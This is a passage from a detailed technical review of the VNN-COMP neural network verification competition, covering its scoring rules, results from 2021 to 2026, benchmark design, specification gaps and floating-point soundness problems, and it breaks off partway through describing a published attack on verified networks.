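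NeuralSAT's result suggests that this floor applies to each benchmark rather than only to the final sum, which Agate's result alone does not settle. Apart from safeNLP, no benchmark in the regular track has more than 200 instances, so without a floor on each benchmark, every error outside safeNLP would deduct at least 7.5 points after scaling. If none of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers were on safeNLP, it would have lost at least 705 points, but it finished only 675 points short of the maximum. The other possibility is that some of its errors were on safeNLP, where each one deducts much less.

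Scaling can also make the order of two tools depend on a third. Suppose there are two benchmarks of 100 instances each. Tool C solves 90 instances of the first and 10 of the second, while tool D solves 60 and 20. If they are the only entrants, C scores 100 + 50 = 150 and D scores 66.7 + 100 = 166.7, so D wins. If a third tool enters and solves all of the second benchmark but none of the first, C's score falls to 110 and D's to 86.7, which puts C ahead of D.

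### How the rules changed

The 2020 edition had no ranking, and teams ran their tools on their own computers. The scoring rules since then have been:

| Edition | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Bonus for speed | If tools disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for an easy counterexample | −100 | 2 for the fastest, 1 for the second | majority vote |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | 2 for the fastest, 1 for the second | a valid counterexample decides |
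| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | −150 | none | a valid counterexample decides |

The move to rented machines in 2021 made results comparable but created a lot of work. The *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021) records that the organisers spent two weeks running the tools. Brix and colleagues add that many installations needed debugging, which involved repeated messages between organisers and teams.

In 2022 the organisers automated the installation and testing of tools. A team entered the address of its code on a website, and the system started a rented machine, installed the tool and ran it on selected benchmarks. The team could watch the output live and repeat the test as often as it liked. Automation allowed the organisers to raise the number of scored benchmarks from eight to 12.

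Under the majority vote used in 2021, a single tool with a real counterexample could lose to several that had missed it. Since 2022, a tool that reports a counterexample has had to supply it. The organisers tightened the check on counterexamples in 2026, after Wu told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025) that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another.

A difference of a few seconds could change a tool's speed bonus. On one ACAS Xu query in 2021, nnenum got 12 points for taking 6.4 seconds, Venus got 11 for 10.5 seconds, and α,β-CROWN got 10 for 64.8 seconds. These times exclude start-up overhead. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, justify excluding it on the grounds that users normally check many instances without restarting the tool. Loading the software and acquiring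 a GPU can take about five seconds, much longer than an easy query.

Overhead was hard to measure. For the 2021 competition, ERAN's developers made their tool start faster on benchmarks that did not need a GPU. This lowered the overhead measured for ERAN as a whole, so its times on the GPU benchmarks came out a few seconds too long. The organisers corrected this after presenting the results. The method of measuring overhead partly determined whether ERAN or Oval, a verifier from Oxford, came third.

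The organisers increased the penalty and dropped the bonus after the 2022 edition. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists both changes without giving reasons. In their overview of the first three editions, Brix and colleagues had called the overhead measurement flawed and noisy, which probably contributed to the end of the bonus. The organisers may have increased the penalty because of their concern about unsound tools, but this is a guess.

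According to the 2024 report, the two tracks were new that year. Before that, the competition limited proposals, allowing each team to propose one benchmark in 2021 and to propose or endorse two in 2022. The vote may have been a way to accept more unusual benchmarks without forcing every team to support them.

### Tuning

The rules let teams tune their tools separately for each benchmark, and in practice for each network. Many verifiers combine several methods with many settings, and a poor choice can make them much slower. In 2022, MN-BaB's developers chose its methods by hand for each benchmark or type of network, and the NNV team still adapts its approach to each benchmark. The results therefore show how well a tool performs when its own developers configure it, and a new user may get much worse results.

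A tool can do well without tuning. NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings on every benchmark, and their tool came fourth in 2026. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, partly to show what people without specialist knowledge can expect. It tries a standard attack and then bound propagation, with no branching. It solved 1,551 regular-track instances, about half as many as α,β-CROWN.

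Brix and colleagues suggested generating random networks as well as random specifications, which would push developers to write tools that configure themselves. Ladner and colleagues still include reducing tuning among their ideas for future editions.

### Caution and time

With the current penalty, a tool that is right with probability p can expect 10p − 150(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 15/16, or about 94%. With the earlier penalty of 100 points, and ignoring the speed bonus, the threshold was about 91%. A tool can check a counterexample by running the network, so most of the risk is in reporting UNSAT.

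The right answer is usually unknown, so a tool loses points for a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Brix and colleagues point out that a program could get full marks on a benchmark with no counterexamples by answering UNSAT to every instance. If negative benchmark totals do count as zero, a tool that cannot solve any instance of a benchmark can also guess without lowering its score.

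Since the bonus ended, a one-second proof has scored the same as one that finishes just before the time limit. Giving up early on a hopeless instance also gains no points, although someone with thousands of queries would want a tool to do so. Brix and colleagues proposed setting a shared time limit for a whole benchmark and letting tools process many instances in one run so that they could reuse earlier results. Neither change had been made by 2026, but benchmark proposers can still reward speed by setting short limits. The CORA team allows an average of 30 seconds per instance in its benchmark for this reason.

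### Breadth over depth

A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so it gets no points for a benchmark it does not support. Bright, the new verifier from the University of Kent, entered 11 benchmarks in 2026 and averaged 91 points on them. NNV averaged about 60 but entered 19, and finished two places higher.

Specialised tools do even worse. FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, uses a fast algorithm for networks with one particular structure, so it could enter only one benchmark in 2022 and came ninth of eleven. Brix and colleagues consider the bias towards breadth a useful incentive because it favours methods that carry over to new problems, but they worry that it discourages new teams. For anyone choosing a verifier for one kind of network, the scores on similar benchmarks are more useful than the overall ranking.

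### The evaluation platform

Each additional six-hour benchmark takes up to 78 machine-hours if all 13 tools enter it. At the 2022 price of about three dollars an hour, that costs roughly $230, not counting test runs. In 2025, teams submitted their tools and benchmarks through a VNN-COMP website hosted by the Technical University of Munich.

In 2026 the organisers published evaluation software that runs the benchmarks on a team's own server in a Docker container, a package that contains a program and everything it needs. The steps are the same as on AWS, so the team can find installation errors and crashes without using the competition's budget. Running times will differ if the server has different hardware, so a local test cannot reliably predict which instances will time out in the final runs.

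Under this arrangement, every team needs a suitable server, and Ladner and colleagues ask any team without one to contact them. If the organisers leave AWS, they will need another way to decide which machines are equivalent, because the current rule relies on Amazon's prices.

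## What seven editions of VNN-COMP show

α,β-CROWN has won all six editions of VNN-COMP that had a ranking. Brix and colleagues describe the first edition, in 2020, as a "friendly competition" with no winner.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no ranking | | | |
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN, 779.7 | VeriNet, 705.0 | ERAN, 643.4, and Oval, 581.8 | 800 |
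| 2022 | α,β-CROWN, 1274.9 | MN-BaB, 1017.5 | VeriNet, 892.4 | 1300 |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN, 930.9 | Marabou, 594.1 | PyRAT, 585.5 | 1000 |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN, 1200.0 | PyRAT, 1000.8 | Marabou, 751.0 | 1200 |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 1566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1430.2 | PyRAT, 1228.4 | 1600 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, 2344.0 | vibecheck, 2278.6 | PyRAT, 1813.6 | 2400 |

(Brix and colleagues count 12 scored benchmarks for 2022, but the winner's total would then have been impossible. Müller and colleagues list three tools that entered 13.)

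The lower places are less certain than first place. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) gave third place to both ERAN and Oval in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, because Oval was 0.9 points ahead of ERAN under an alternative measure of start-up time.

Marabou came second in 2023, but would have come fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT, without its points on ViT, a benchmark of small image-classifying Transformers. It reported 200 proofs on ViT, a third of all the instances it solved that year. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), Brix, Bak and colleagues note that they later found a soundness problem in these results, caused by the optimiser Gurobi.

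The 2024 scores are the original ones from *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). NeuralSAT and CORA lost points because some of their correct answers were in an unexpected format, which left NeuralSAT with a score of 0. The organisers published corrected results in an appendix.

The organisers ranked the seven tools in the 2025 competition twice because some counterexamples worked only on certain machines. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, α,β-CROWN's score rose from 1566.9 to the maximum of 1600, but the top four places stayed the same.

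The winner's lead over the runner-up has shrunk every year since 2023, from 34% of the highest possible score to 17%, 9% and then 3%. Most early rivals have left. VeriNet last competed in 2022, as did ETH Zurich with MN-BaB. The only tool to have entered all seven editions is nnenum.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report eleven teams but rank thirteen tools, probably because Stony Brook entered both nnenum and vibecheck, and Vanderbilt entered both NNV and n2v. The regular track had 3,373 instances.

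| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Main technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | bound propagation, branching |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | mixture of most known techniques |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | zonotopes, branching |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | clause learning, bound propagation |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | star sets |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | zonotopes, branching |
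| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | bound propagation, branching |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | star sets |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | bound propagation, no branching |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | bounds on sets, branching |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | star sets |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | sampling |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | interval arithmetic, branching |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. That figure depends quite heavily on safeNLP, where it solved all 1,080 queries. Without safeNLP, it solved 91%. It solved every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left open, 190 were in five image benchmarks, including 77 in ViT and 40 in CIFAR-100.

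α,β-CROWN received full marks on 21 benchmarks, and most of the points it lost were on ViT. ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and so scored only 61.5. If ACT's answers are right, a new tool from a small team is far ahead of every other tool on these networks. But no tool found a counterexample on ViT, so the competition could not have exposed a false proof there. ACT also gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, and Marabou's perfect result on ViT in 2023 turned out to be unreliable. Without ACT's ViT results, α,β-CROWN would have scored about 2382 and vibecheck about 2313.

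Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding agent, solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found six more counterexamples than Vibecheck but scored lower because it also gave one wrong answer.

Penalties probably also kept NeuralSAT out of third place. It answered 963 of the safeNLP queries correctly but scored 0 on that benchmark because of its errors. Without those penalties, it would have scored 89.2 there and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

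### How far the methods have converged

In 2022 Müller and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. The next three reports repeat this almost word for word, and Ladner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for 2026.

In 2020, all VNN-COMP teams used only CPUs. In 2021, only one of the top four tools still ran on CPUs alone, and in 2022 the top three all used GPUs and branch and bound.

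From 2023 to 2025, the organisers' description fitted the winner but not all the tools immediately behind it. Marabou, a solver without GPU support, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, took second and third place between them in both 2023 and 2024. PyRAT came third again in 2025, running on a machine without a GPU.

By 2026 the top four tools all used GPUs and split queries into cases. They computed fairly loose bounds for many cases at once, then split the cases that remained open. They differ in how they bound each case and what information they keep from it. PyRAT, for example, uses zonotopes, and NeuralSAT stores learned clauses. This supports a broader version of the organisers' claim, in which linear bounds are one of several workable choices.

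A tool can use the techniques of the winner, α,β-CROWN, without matching its results. Bright also runs bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU, but on CIFAR-100 it found 89 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 127. Bright is still under development and may lack some of the older tool's refinements, such as cutting planes.

Other methods can match the leaders on some problems. In 2023 nnenum, which uses star sets and no GPU, was the only tool to solve all 186 ACAS Xu queries. In 2026 it solved every instance of LinearizeNN and of the Collins benchmark on aircraft equipment. These two benchmarks no longer separate the tools well, since nine tools solved all of LinearizeNN and seven solved all of the Collins benchmark.

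The differences are clearer on LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a neural controller. Its network has just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's properties, 68 each.

The fastest tool can change from one query to the next, even on the same benchmark. On one ACAS Xu query in 2026, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.37. On another, nnenum took 61.5 seconds, α,β-CROWN 2.26 and PyRAT 1.83. This affected the results when speed still earned points. In 2021, nnenum came first on ACAS Xu and Oval came first on its own team's benchmark, although α,β-CROWN solved as many instances as the winner on each. Someone with many similar queries may therefore gain from trying several tools, even if one can solve nearly everything.

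### What a simple verifier can do

Konstantin Kaulen kept his verifier SuperSimple deliberately basic, and its results give an idea of how many instances need advanced methods. It uses only CROWN and α-CROWN for proofs, without branching, and it ran on a machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple solved 46% of the regular-track instances, but most of its successes were counterexamples.

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
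|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, all benchmarks | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs, all benchmarks | 544 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples, without safeNLP | 345 | 520 |
| Proofs, without safeNLP | 383 | 1,564 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The advanced methods therefore contribute mainly to proofs, which testing cannot provide. On CIFAR-100, the two tools each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 127 proofs, while SuperSimple found none.

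Even simple methods can find many counterexamples on small networks. The 2021 results include an entry called "randgen", which appears to have tried random inputs. It found 28 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, but only two on the image benchmark cifar2020, where the best tool found 43.

The gap in proofs reflects more than the value of branching. α,β-CROWN had a GPU, and its developers could tune it for each benchmark. The gap also depends on which instances the benchmark proposers choose. For example, SuperSimple found no proofs on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Kaulen had deliberately weighted towards slow queries. It would probably do better on an ordinary set of queries about the same networks.

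SuperSimple also helps to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of the 150 instances of MalBeware, a benchmark of malware classifiers. On the CORA team's benchmark it solved 147, while the best tools solved 152. A developer can score well on either without any of the methods that took the field years to develop. (The 28 instances of the CORA benchmark that remain open are another matter, since no tool solved more than 152 of the 180.)

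### Comparing one year with another

A tool's score depends on how well the best tool did, so it is a poor measure of progress. In 2023 α,β-CROWN solved 42 instances of a traffic-sign benchmark and received 100 points. In 2026 it solved 36 and again received 100 points, because no other tool solved more. A score of 2344 out of 2400 therefore does not mean that the tool solved 98% of the problems.

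The numbers of instances solved are more informative, and several benchmarks have stayed in the competition for years.

| Benchmark | Instances in 2026 | α,β-CROWN, 2023 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | PyRAT, 2023 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 185 | 186 | 182 | 186 |
| Lattice networks | 32 | 32 | 32 | 22 | 32 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 194 | 40 | 163 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 15 |
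| ViT | 200 | 79 | 123 | no result | 70 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 42 | 36 | 8 | 1 |

PyRAT improved a lot on nn4sys, as did α,β-CROWN on ViT. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but they do not come only from better algorithms. PyRAT moved to a machine with a GPU in 2026, and both teams have had three more years to adapt their tools to these benchmarks.

A benchmark's instances can also change while its name stays the same. On the Collins benchmark, 27 of the 62 instances had counterexamples in 2023, but 17 did in 2026. New instances may also explain the lower numbers on the traffic signs benchmark. The stricter check on counterexamples in 2026 could also have lowered them, because the tools' only successes on that benchmark were counterexamples.

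ACAS Xu has a fixed list of queries, but tools have little room left to improve on it, since four had already solved 185 of the 186 in 2021. The organisers kept cifar2020 as an unscored benchmark in 2021 and 2022 to track progress, but by 2022 too few of its instances remained unsolved to show much further improvement. Bak, Liu and Johnson saw clear improvements in speed and scale between 2020 and 2021, but could not tell how much of this came from better methods rather than better hardware.

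Brix and colleagues suggested choosing one hard and representative benchmark each year and scoring it again in later editions. Every report since 2022 has listed benchmarks for tracking progress as an idea for the future, but the organisers have yet to introduce them. Running old tools on new benchmarks would not solve the problem, because developers tuned those tools for the benchmarks of their own year.

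## What the benchmarks ask of a network

VNN-COMP gives the same points for every correct answer, whatever the property is about. The 30 benchmarks of 2026 cover very different properties, from changes to a single pixel to the stability of a quadrotor. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Benchmarks | Instances | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | 12 | 1,207 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, Challenging Certified Training, CORA, ViT, VGGNet16, traffic signs, MetaRoom, distribution shifts, YOLO, CCTSDB-YOLO, cGAN |
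| Control and physical systems | 9 | 619 | ACAS Xu, isomorphic ACAS Xu, monotonic ACAS Xu, adaptive cruise control, Cersyve, LSNC-ReLU, LinearizeNN, Collins aircraft equipment, ml4acopf |
| Computer systems | 2 | 344 | nn4sys, MalBeware |
| Synthetic tests of verifiers | 4 | 312 | ReluSplitter, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, lattice networks |
| Other | 3 | 1,136 | safeNLP, Smart Turn, Collins Aerospace |

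The sorting is approximate, because Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions for seven of the benchmarks, including all six in the extended track.

Nine of the 12 image benchmarks concern the local robustness of a classifier. YOLO extends this to object detection, requiring that at least one of the network's predicted boxes still identify the same object after the image has changed. Since every benchmark has the same weight in the final score, the 11 image benchmarks in the regular track account for 46% of that track's available points. safeNLP, which uses sentence classifiers, contains 30% of all instances but accounts for only 4% of those points.

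### Requirements written by engineers

For most robustness benchmarks, a script generates the specifications from a dataset, but writing the ACAS Xu properties took expert knowledge. Cordeiro and colleagues credit nine of the ten properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Four of the ten now apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 queries.

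The benchmark is still in use after nine years, but it is no longer hard. The first 45 queries in the 2026 results appear to be property 1 on each network in turn. Reluplex took 110 hours to solve 41 of them, but PyRAT proved each of the 45 in less than three seconds. PyRAT was one of three tools that solved all 186 queries. The benchmark is still useful for testing new tools such as n2v, which solved only 118.

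Few other benchmarks have specifications of this kind, probably because they are hard to write. Somebody has to know what the network should do in a given situation and be able to express it as numerical limits. Even the ten ACAS Xu properties cover only some situations and don't fully define a good collision-avoidance system.

### A hundredth of a millimetre

In MetaRoom, a convolutional network assigns one of 20 labels to each picture a robot's camera takes indoors. The label should stay the same when the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The movements are about 0.01 millimetres and the turns about 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than the camera movements of any working robot.

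The specification is also broader than this description suggests. As the camera moves along one axis, its pictures form a curve in the space of all images. The proposers computed these pictures from a detailed three-dimensional map of the room and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Their input condition is the box between these limits, which has 5,376 dimensions. A proof for the box covers every picture on the curve, but the box also contains a huge number of images that no camera position would produce. The leading tools proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six, any of which could be an image that the camera could never take.

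### A very large network and a single pixel

The VGGNet16 benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues give. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark to push verifiers towards larger networks. Its specifications cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

This benchmark is easier than its number of parameters suggests. When only one pixel can change, most neurons in the early convolutional layers keep the same value, because each receives input from only a small patch of the image. Few neurons are then unstable, and the bounds stay tight. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, with 20 minutes for each, and three other tools proved at least 15. But only two tools could prove anything about the 275-parameter network in LSNC-ReLU. A claim that a verifier handles networks with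 138 million parameters therefore means little without the size of the input region.

### How instances get chosen

Thirteen of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track come from groups that also entered a tool in 2026. Developers of other verifiers contributed three more: ACAS Xu, the lattice networks and the distribution shifts. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (2020) warned that developers who choose their own benchmarks may select problems that do not represent the wider population. Its example is from SMT solving, where a benchmark built from the output of one kind of program analysis would contain only formulas joined by "and".

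Tool developers do know which problems are just within reach, and they use this knowledge to choose instances. The α,β-CROWN team built the CIFAR-100 benchmark in three steps:

1. Take two classifiers that the team had trained with the help of CROWN.
2. Discard every test image for which CROWN alone can prove robustness.
3. Choose 100 of the remaining images at random for each network, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. About 18% of the instances have known adversarial examples, which the team kept in order to expose unsound verifiers.

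The team filtered Tiny ImageNet in a similar way, which largely explains why SuperSimple found no proofs on either benchmark. The filtering also makes the results a poor measure of the networks' robustness. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, but this 64% understates the share of images on which the networks are robust, because the team had already removed the easy proofs.

It is unclear which tools such a filter favours. It removes instances that are easy for CROWN but might be hard for a zonotope-based tool, and keeps those that are hard for CROWN but might be easy for another method. This should help the proposers' competitors. But networks trained with CROWN probably suit tools that compute similar bounds.

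Other proposers use attacks as filters. The ml4acopf team, for example, adjusted the size of the input changes and the permitted violations until a standard attack could no longer easily find a counterexample.

The limit of six hours per benchmark restricts how hard an instance can be. The traffic signs benchmark had 45 specifications, so each got 480 seconds. SafeNLP has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each. The quadrotor proofs that took α,β-CROWN about a day or longer could not be competition instances. The competition therefore rewards developers for proofs that take seconds or minutes, even though someone certifying an aircraft part might be willing to wait a week.

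### Too easy or too hard

α,β-CROWN solved every instance of 19 of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, and on ten of them at least three tools did so. Even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, got full marks on LinearizeNN and on the lattice networks. Their networks have four and two inputs, few enough for sampling to give the right answer even though it proves nothing.

Li and Nguyen (2025) write in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* that many instances have become trivial, while no tool can solve many of the others. Retraining a network can produce instances of intermediate difficulty, but it takes a lot of computation, and nobody knows the correct answers for the new network. Their program, ReluSplitter, instead rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

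It relies on the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. In an example from the paper, a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), with x1 between 1 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2. The value before the ReLU lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active and a verifier never has to split it. ReluSplitter picks a number inside this range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3.5)
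b = ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 3.5)
c = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

Since a − b equals x1 + x2 − 3.5, c is the original neuron's output. But a and b are both unstable. The whole example network had two unstable neurons before the change and four after it, so the number of combinations a verifier may have to consider rises from 4 to 16. (Whenever a is active, b is inactive, so a verifier that recognised the pair could undo the trick.)

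Li and Nguyen tested ReluSplitter on instances that the verifiers could already solve. For comparison, they enlarged each network in the same way without adding unstable neurons. On 41 queries about digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN took 12.6 times as long on average for the destabilised networks, but only 7% longer for the networks that were just enlarged. With the destabilised networks, the median query took 10% longer and the worst about 150 times as long. Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 queries, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one, and NeuralSAT, which comes from Nguyen's own group, on none. On convolutional networks, 55 of the new instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only seven of these were solved when the time limit was raised tenfold.

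The competition has included such instances since 2025. In 2026 there were 120, made from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks, with the unmodified instances included for comparison. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all of them, while PyRAT solved 94. ReluSplitter can still distinguish between tools, but not between the top two, at least at this setting. It also makes queries harder without making the property more useful, since the specification stays the same.

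*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* takes a different approach and constructs new instances whose correct answer follows from the construction.

### What robustness leaves out

Local robustness is a convenient specification because anyone with a dataset can generate thousands of instances without asking an expert. It also tests for a real weakness of neural networks, their vulnerability to adversarial examples. Even *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which looks for an alternative, calls it a fair and effective testbed. Critics argue that it is a poor stand-in for safety.

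Part of the problem is that the regions are so small. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call the usual approach "data as specification", meaning that it defines correct behaviour only around known examples. They compared handwritten digits in the test and training sets and found that a test digit can differ from its nearest training image by much more than an adversarial example does. The region that a verifier can prove robust around a training image has to stop short of the nearest adversarial example, so it won't reach such a test digit either. In their experiments, the regions around the training images covered none of the test images, so proving robustness around every training image could still leave new digits without any guarantee.

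Cordeiro and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty in terms of the "data manifold", the inputs that a network will meet in operation. It is usually a small part of the input space, and there is no reason to demand any particular behaviour outside it. But in most cases nobody has a precise definition of it. A small box around a photograph is a poor substitute because it leaves out nearly all other realistic photographs and includes patterns of noise that no camera would record. Including this noise is a bigger problem for a robot whose only threats are poor lighting and a shaking camera than for a system whose attacker can edit the pixels directly and so produce any image in the box.

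### The embedding gap

Engineers who know what a system should do still have to translate that requirement into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) shows step by step how its language bridges the gap between the two, known as the embedding gap.

Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The proof has three parts:

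1. In Agda, they prove that the car stays on the road if its controller obeys a certain rule. Whenever the current reading r and the previous reading p are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output y must keep y + 2r − p between −1.25 and 1.25.
2. The network receives scaled readings between 0 and 1, not metres. The Vehicle compiler substitutes r = 8·x0 − 4 and p = 8·x1 − 4 into the rule.
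3. Marabou checks the resulting queries. A counterexample would have x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y either at most 2.75 or at least 5.25.

Nobody could tell from the last line that it is about a car, so a mistake in translating by hand would be hard to notice. A competition instance normally contains only the third part, so a tool's score doesn't measure whether the translation was right.

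Sometimes an exact translation is impractical. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. Listing the two values as separate cases is exact, but each such input doubles the number of cases. Specification writers therefore usually allow any value from 0 to 1, so the verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, a value the real input cannot take.

A few benchmarks narrow the gap by placing another network before the one under test. In LinearizeNN, the inputs are an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A generator network turns these into a camera image, which the controller uses to steer. The distribution shifts benchmark also uses a generator, to produce slanted handwriting. These input conditions describe something in the world, but the proof applies only to images the generator can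 produce. The cGAN benchmark checks whether a generator draws a vehicle at the requested distance, as judged by another network. Tools found counterexamples in 12 of its 21 instances, which gives some reason for caution about relying on generators.

### Properties of every state

Control systems offer a way to avoid small regions altogether. Cersyve, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University proposed, requires its properties to hold over a system's whole bounded state space. Each instance concerns a neural safety certificate, a network V that marks some of the system's states as safe. In the usual form, V(x) ≤ 0 means that state x is marked safe. If x′ is the state that follows x under the controller, two conditions must hold for every x:

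V(x) ≤ 0 implies that x meets the safety constraint
V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(x′) ≤ 0

Together, the two conditions guarantee that a system starting in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs. The second keeps it in marked states, and the first ensures that these are all safe. The proposers combined the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, so an ordinary verifier can handle the query. The query's input condition is just a lower and upper limit on each state variable.

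Six of the 12 instances in 2026 had counterexamples, and tools proved the other six. The proposers supply a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task, so the fine-tuned certificates probably hold and the pre-trained ones fail. Three tools solved all 12 instances.

This is a much stronger kind of result than robustness around a photograph, but it depends on having a state with only two to six variables and equations for how that state changes, and image classifiers have neither. The equations may also be inexact. In LSNC-ReLU, a related benchmark about stability, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the physics of a quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to approximate it. A proof then applies to the approximate physics, and someone still has to bound how far the real quadrotor can deviate from it.

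### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues propose a specification for classifiers based on neuron activations rather than distances between images. For each class, they record which neurons are active, and which are inactive, on at least a share δ of the class's training images. These neurons and their states form the class's activation pattern. The verifier must prove that the network assigns the class to every input that follows this pattern.

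The choice of δ involves a trade-off. The test set contains 980 images of the digit 0:

| δ | Zeros that follow the pattern | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

A lower δ adds more neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter. Geng and colleagues covered up to 84% of the test images with patterns that a verifier could prove. They also combined patterns with ordinary robustness regions, which let them prove regions up to ten times larger on CIFAR-10.

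The weakness of this approach is that the specification comes from the network itself. A proof shows that the network will classify any input with this activation pattern as a zero, but not that the input is a zero. If the network has learned to respond to the wrong feature, the pattern will include that mistake. The method is probably more useful for deciding which individual predictions to trust than for defining what a network should do. None of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses activation patterns, although VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express conditions on hidden neurons.

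### Industrial cases

Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark that tests both robustness and engineering requirements. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. Some specifications change between 2 and 16 of the readings by 5% to 40%, far more than in most image benchmarks. Others require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as the readings shift, or to stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. The nn4sys networks for databases and video streaming have similar specifications, which limit prediction errors and require larger inputs to give larger outputs.

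Such properties are closer to what a user needs, but the two benchmarks that use them have not so far been harder, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance of both. A second benchmark from Collins has 1.2 million inputs, compared with 400 to 800 in the first, but only six instances, and four tools found a counterexample for each of them. Companies that want verifiers to get better at solving their problems will need to contribute harder instances, which means publishing networks and requirements they may prefer to keep private.

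## Wrong answers, rounding errors and checkable proofs

Most verifiers return the answer UNSAT without any evidence that a user could check. If that answer is wrong, nobody may notice.

Verifiers give wrong answers for two main reasons. They are complicated programs and contain ordinary bugs. They also usually assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but in practice it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation.

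### How rounding changes a result

Single precision, the usual number format in machine learning, stores about seven significant digits. In this format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 because 2^24 + 1 can't be represented exactly. Double precision, which stores more digits, gives the correct answer of 1.

The order of operations also affects the result. Szász and colleagues show that in double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may use a different order on each machine, or even in each run. A VNN-LIB 2.0 specification can include a number type, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, an ONNX file does not fix the order of operations. The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on different computers.

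### An attack on "verified" networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these small differences into an attack. Their target was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had developed. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and did the following for each test image:

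1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust around it. Dimming it by another ten-millionth made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find a permitted change to the image that left the correct class with almost no lead over the others.
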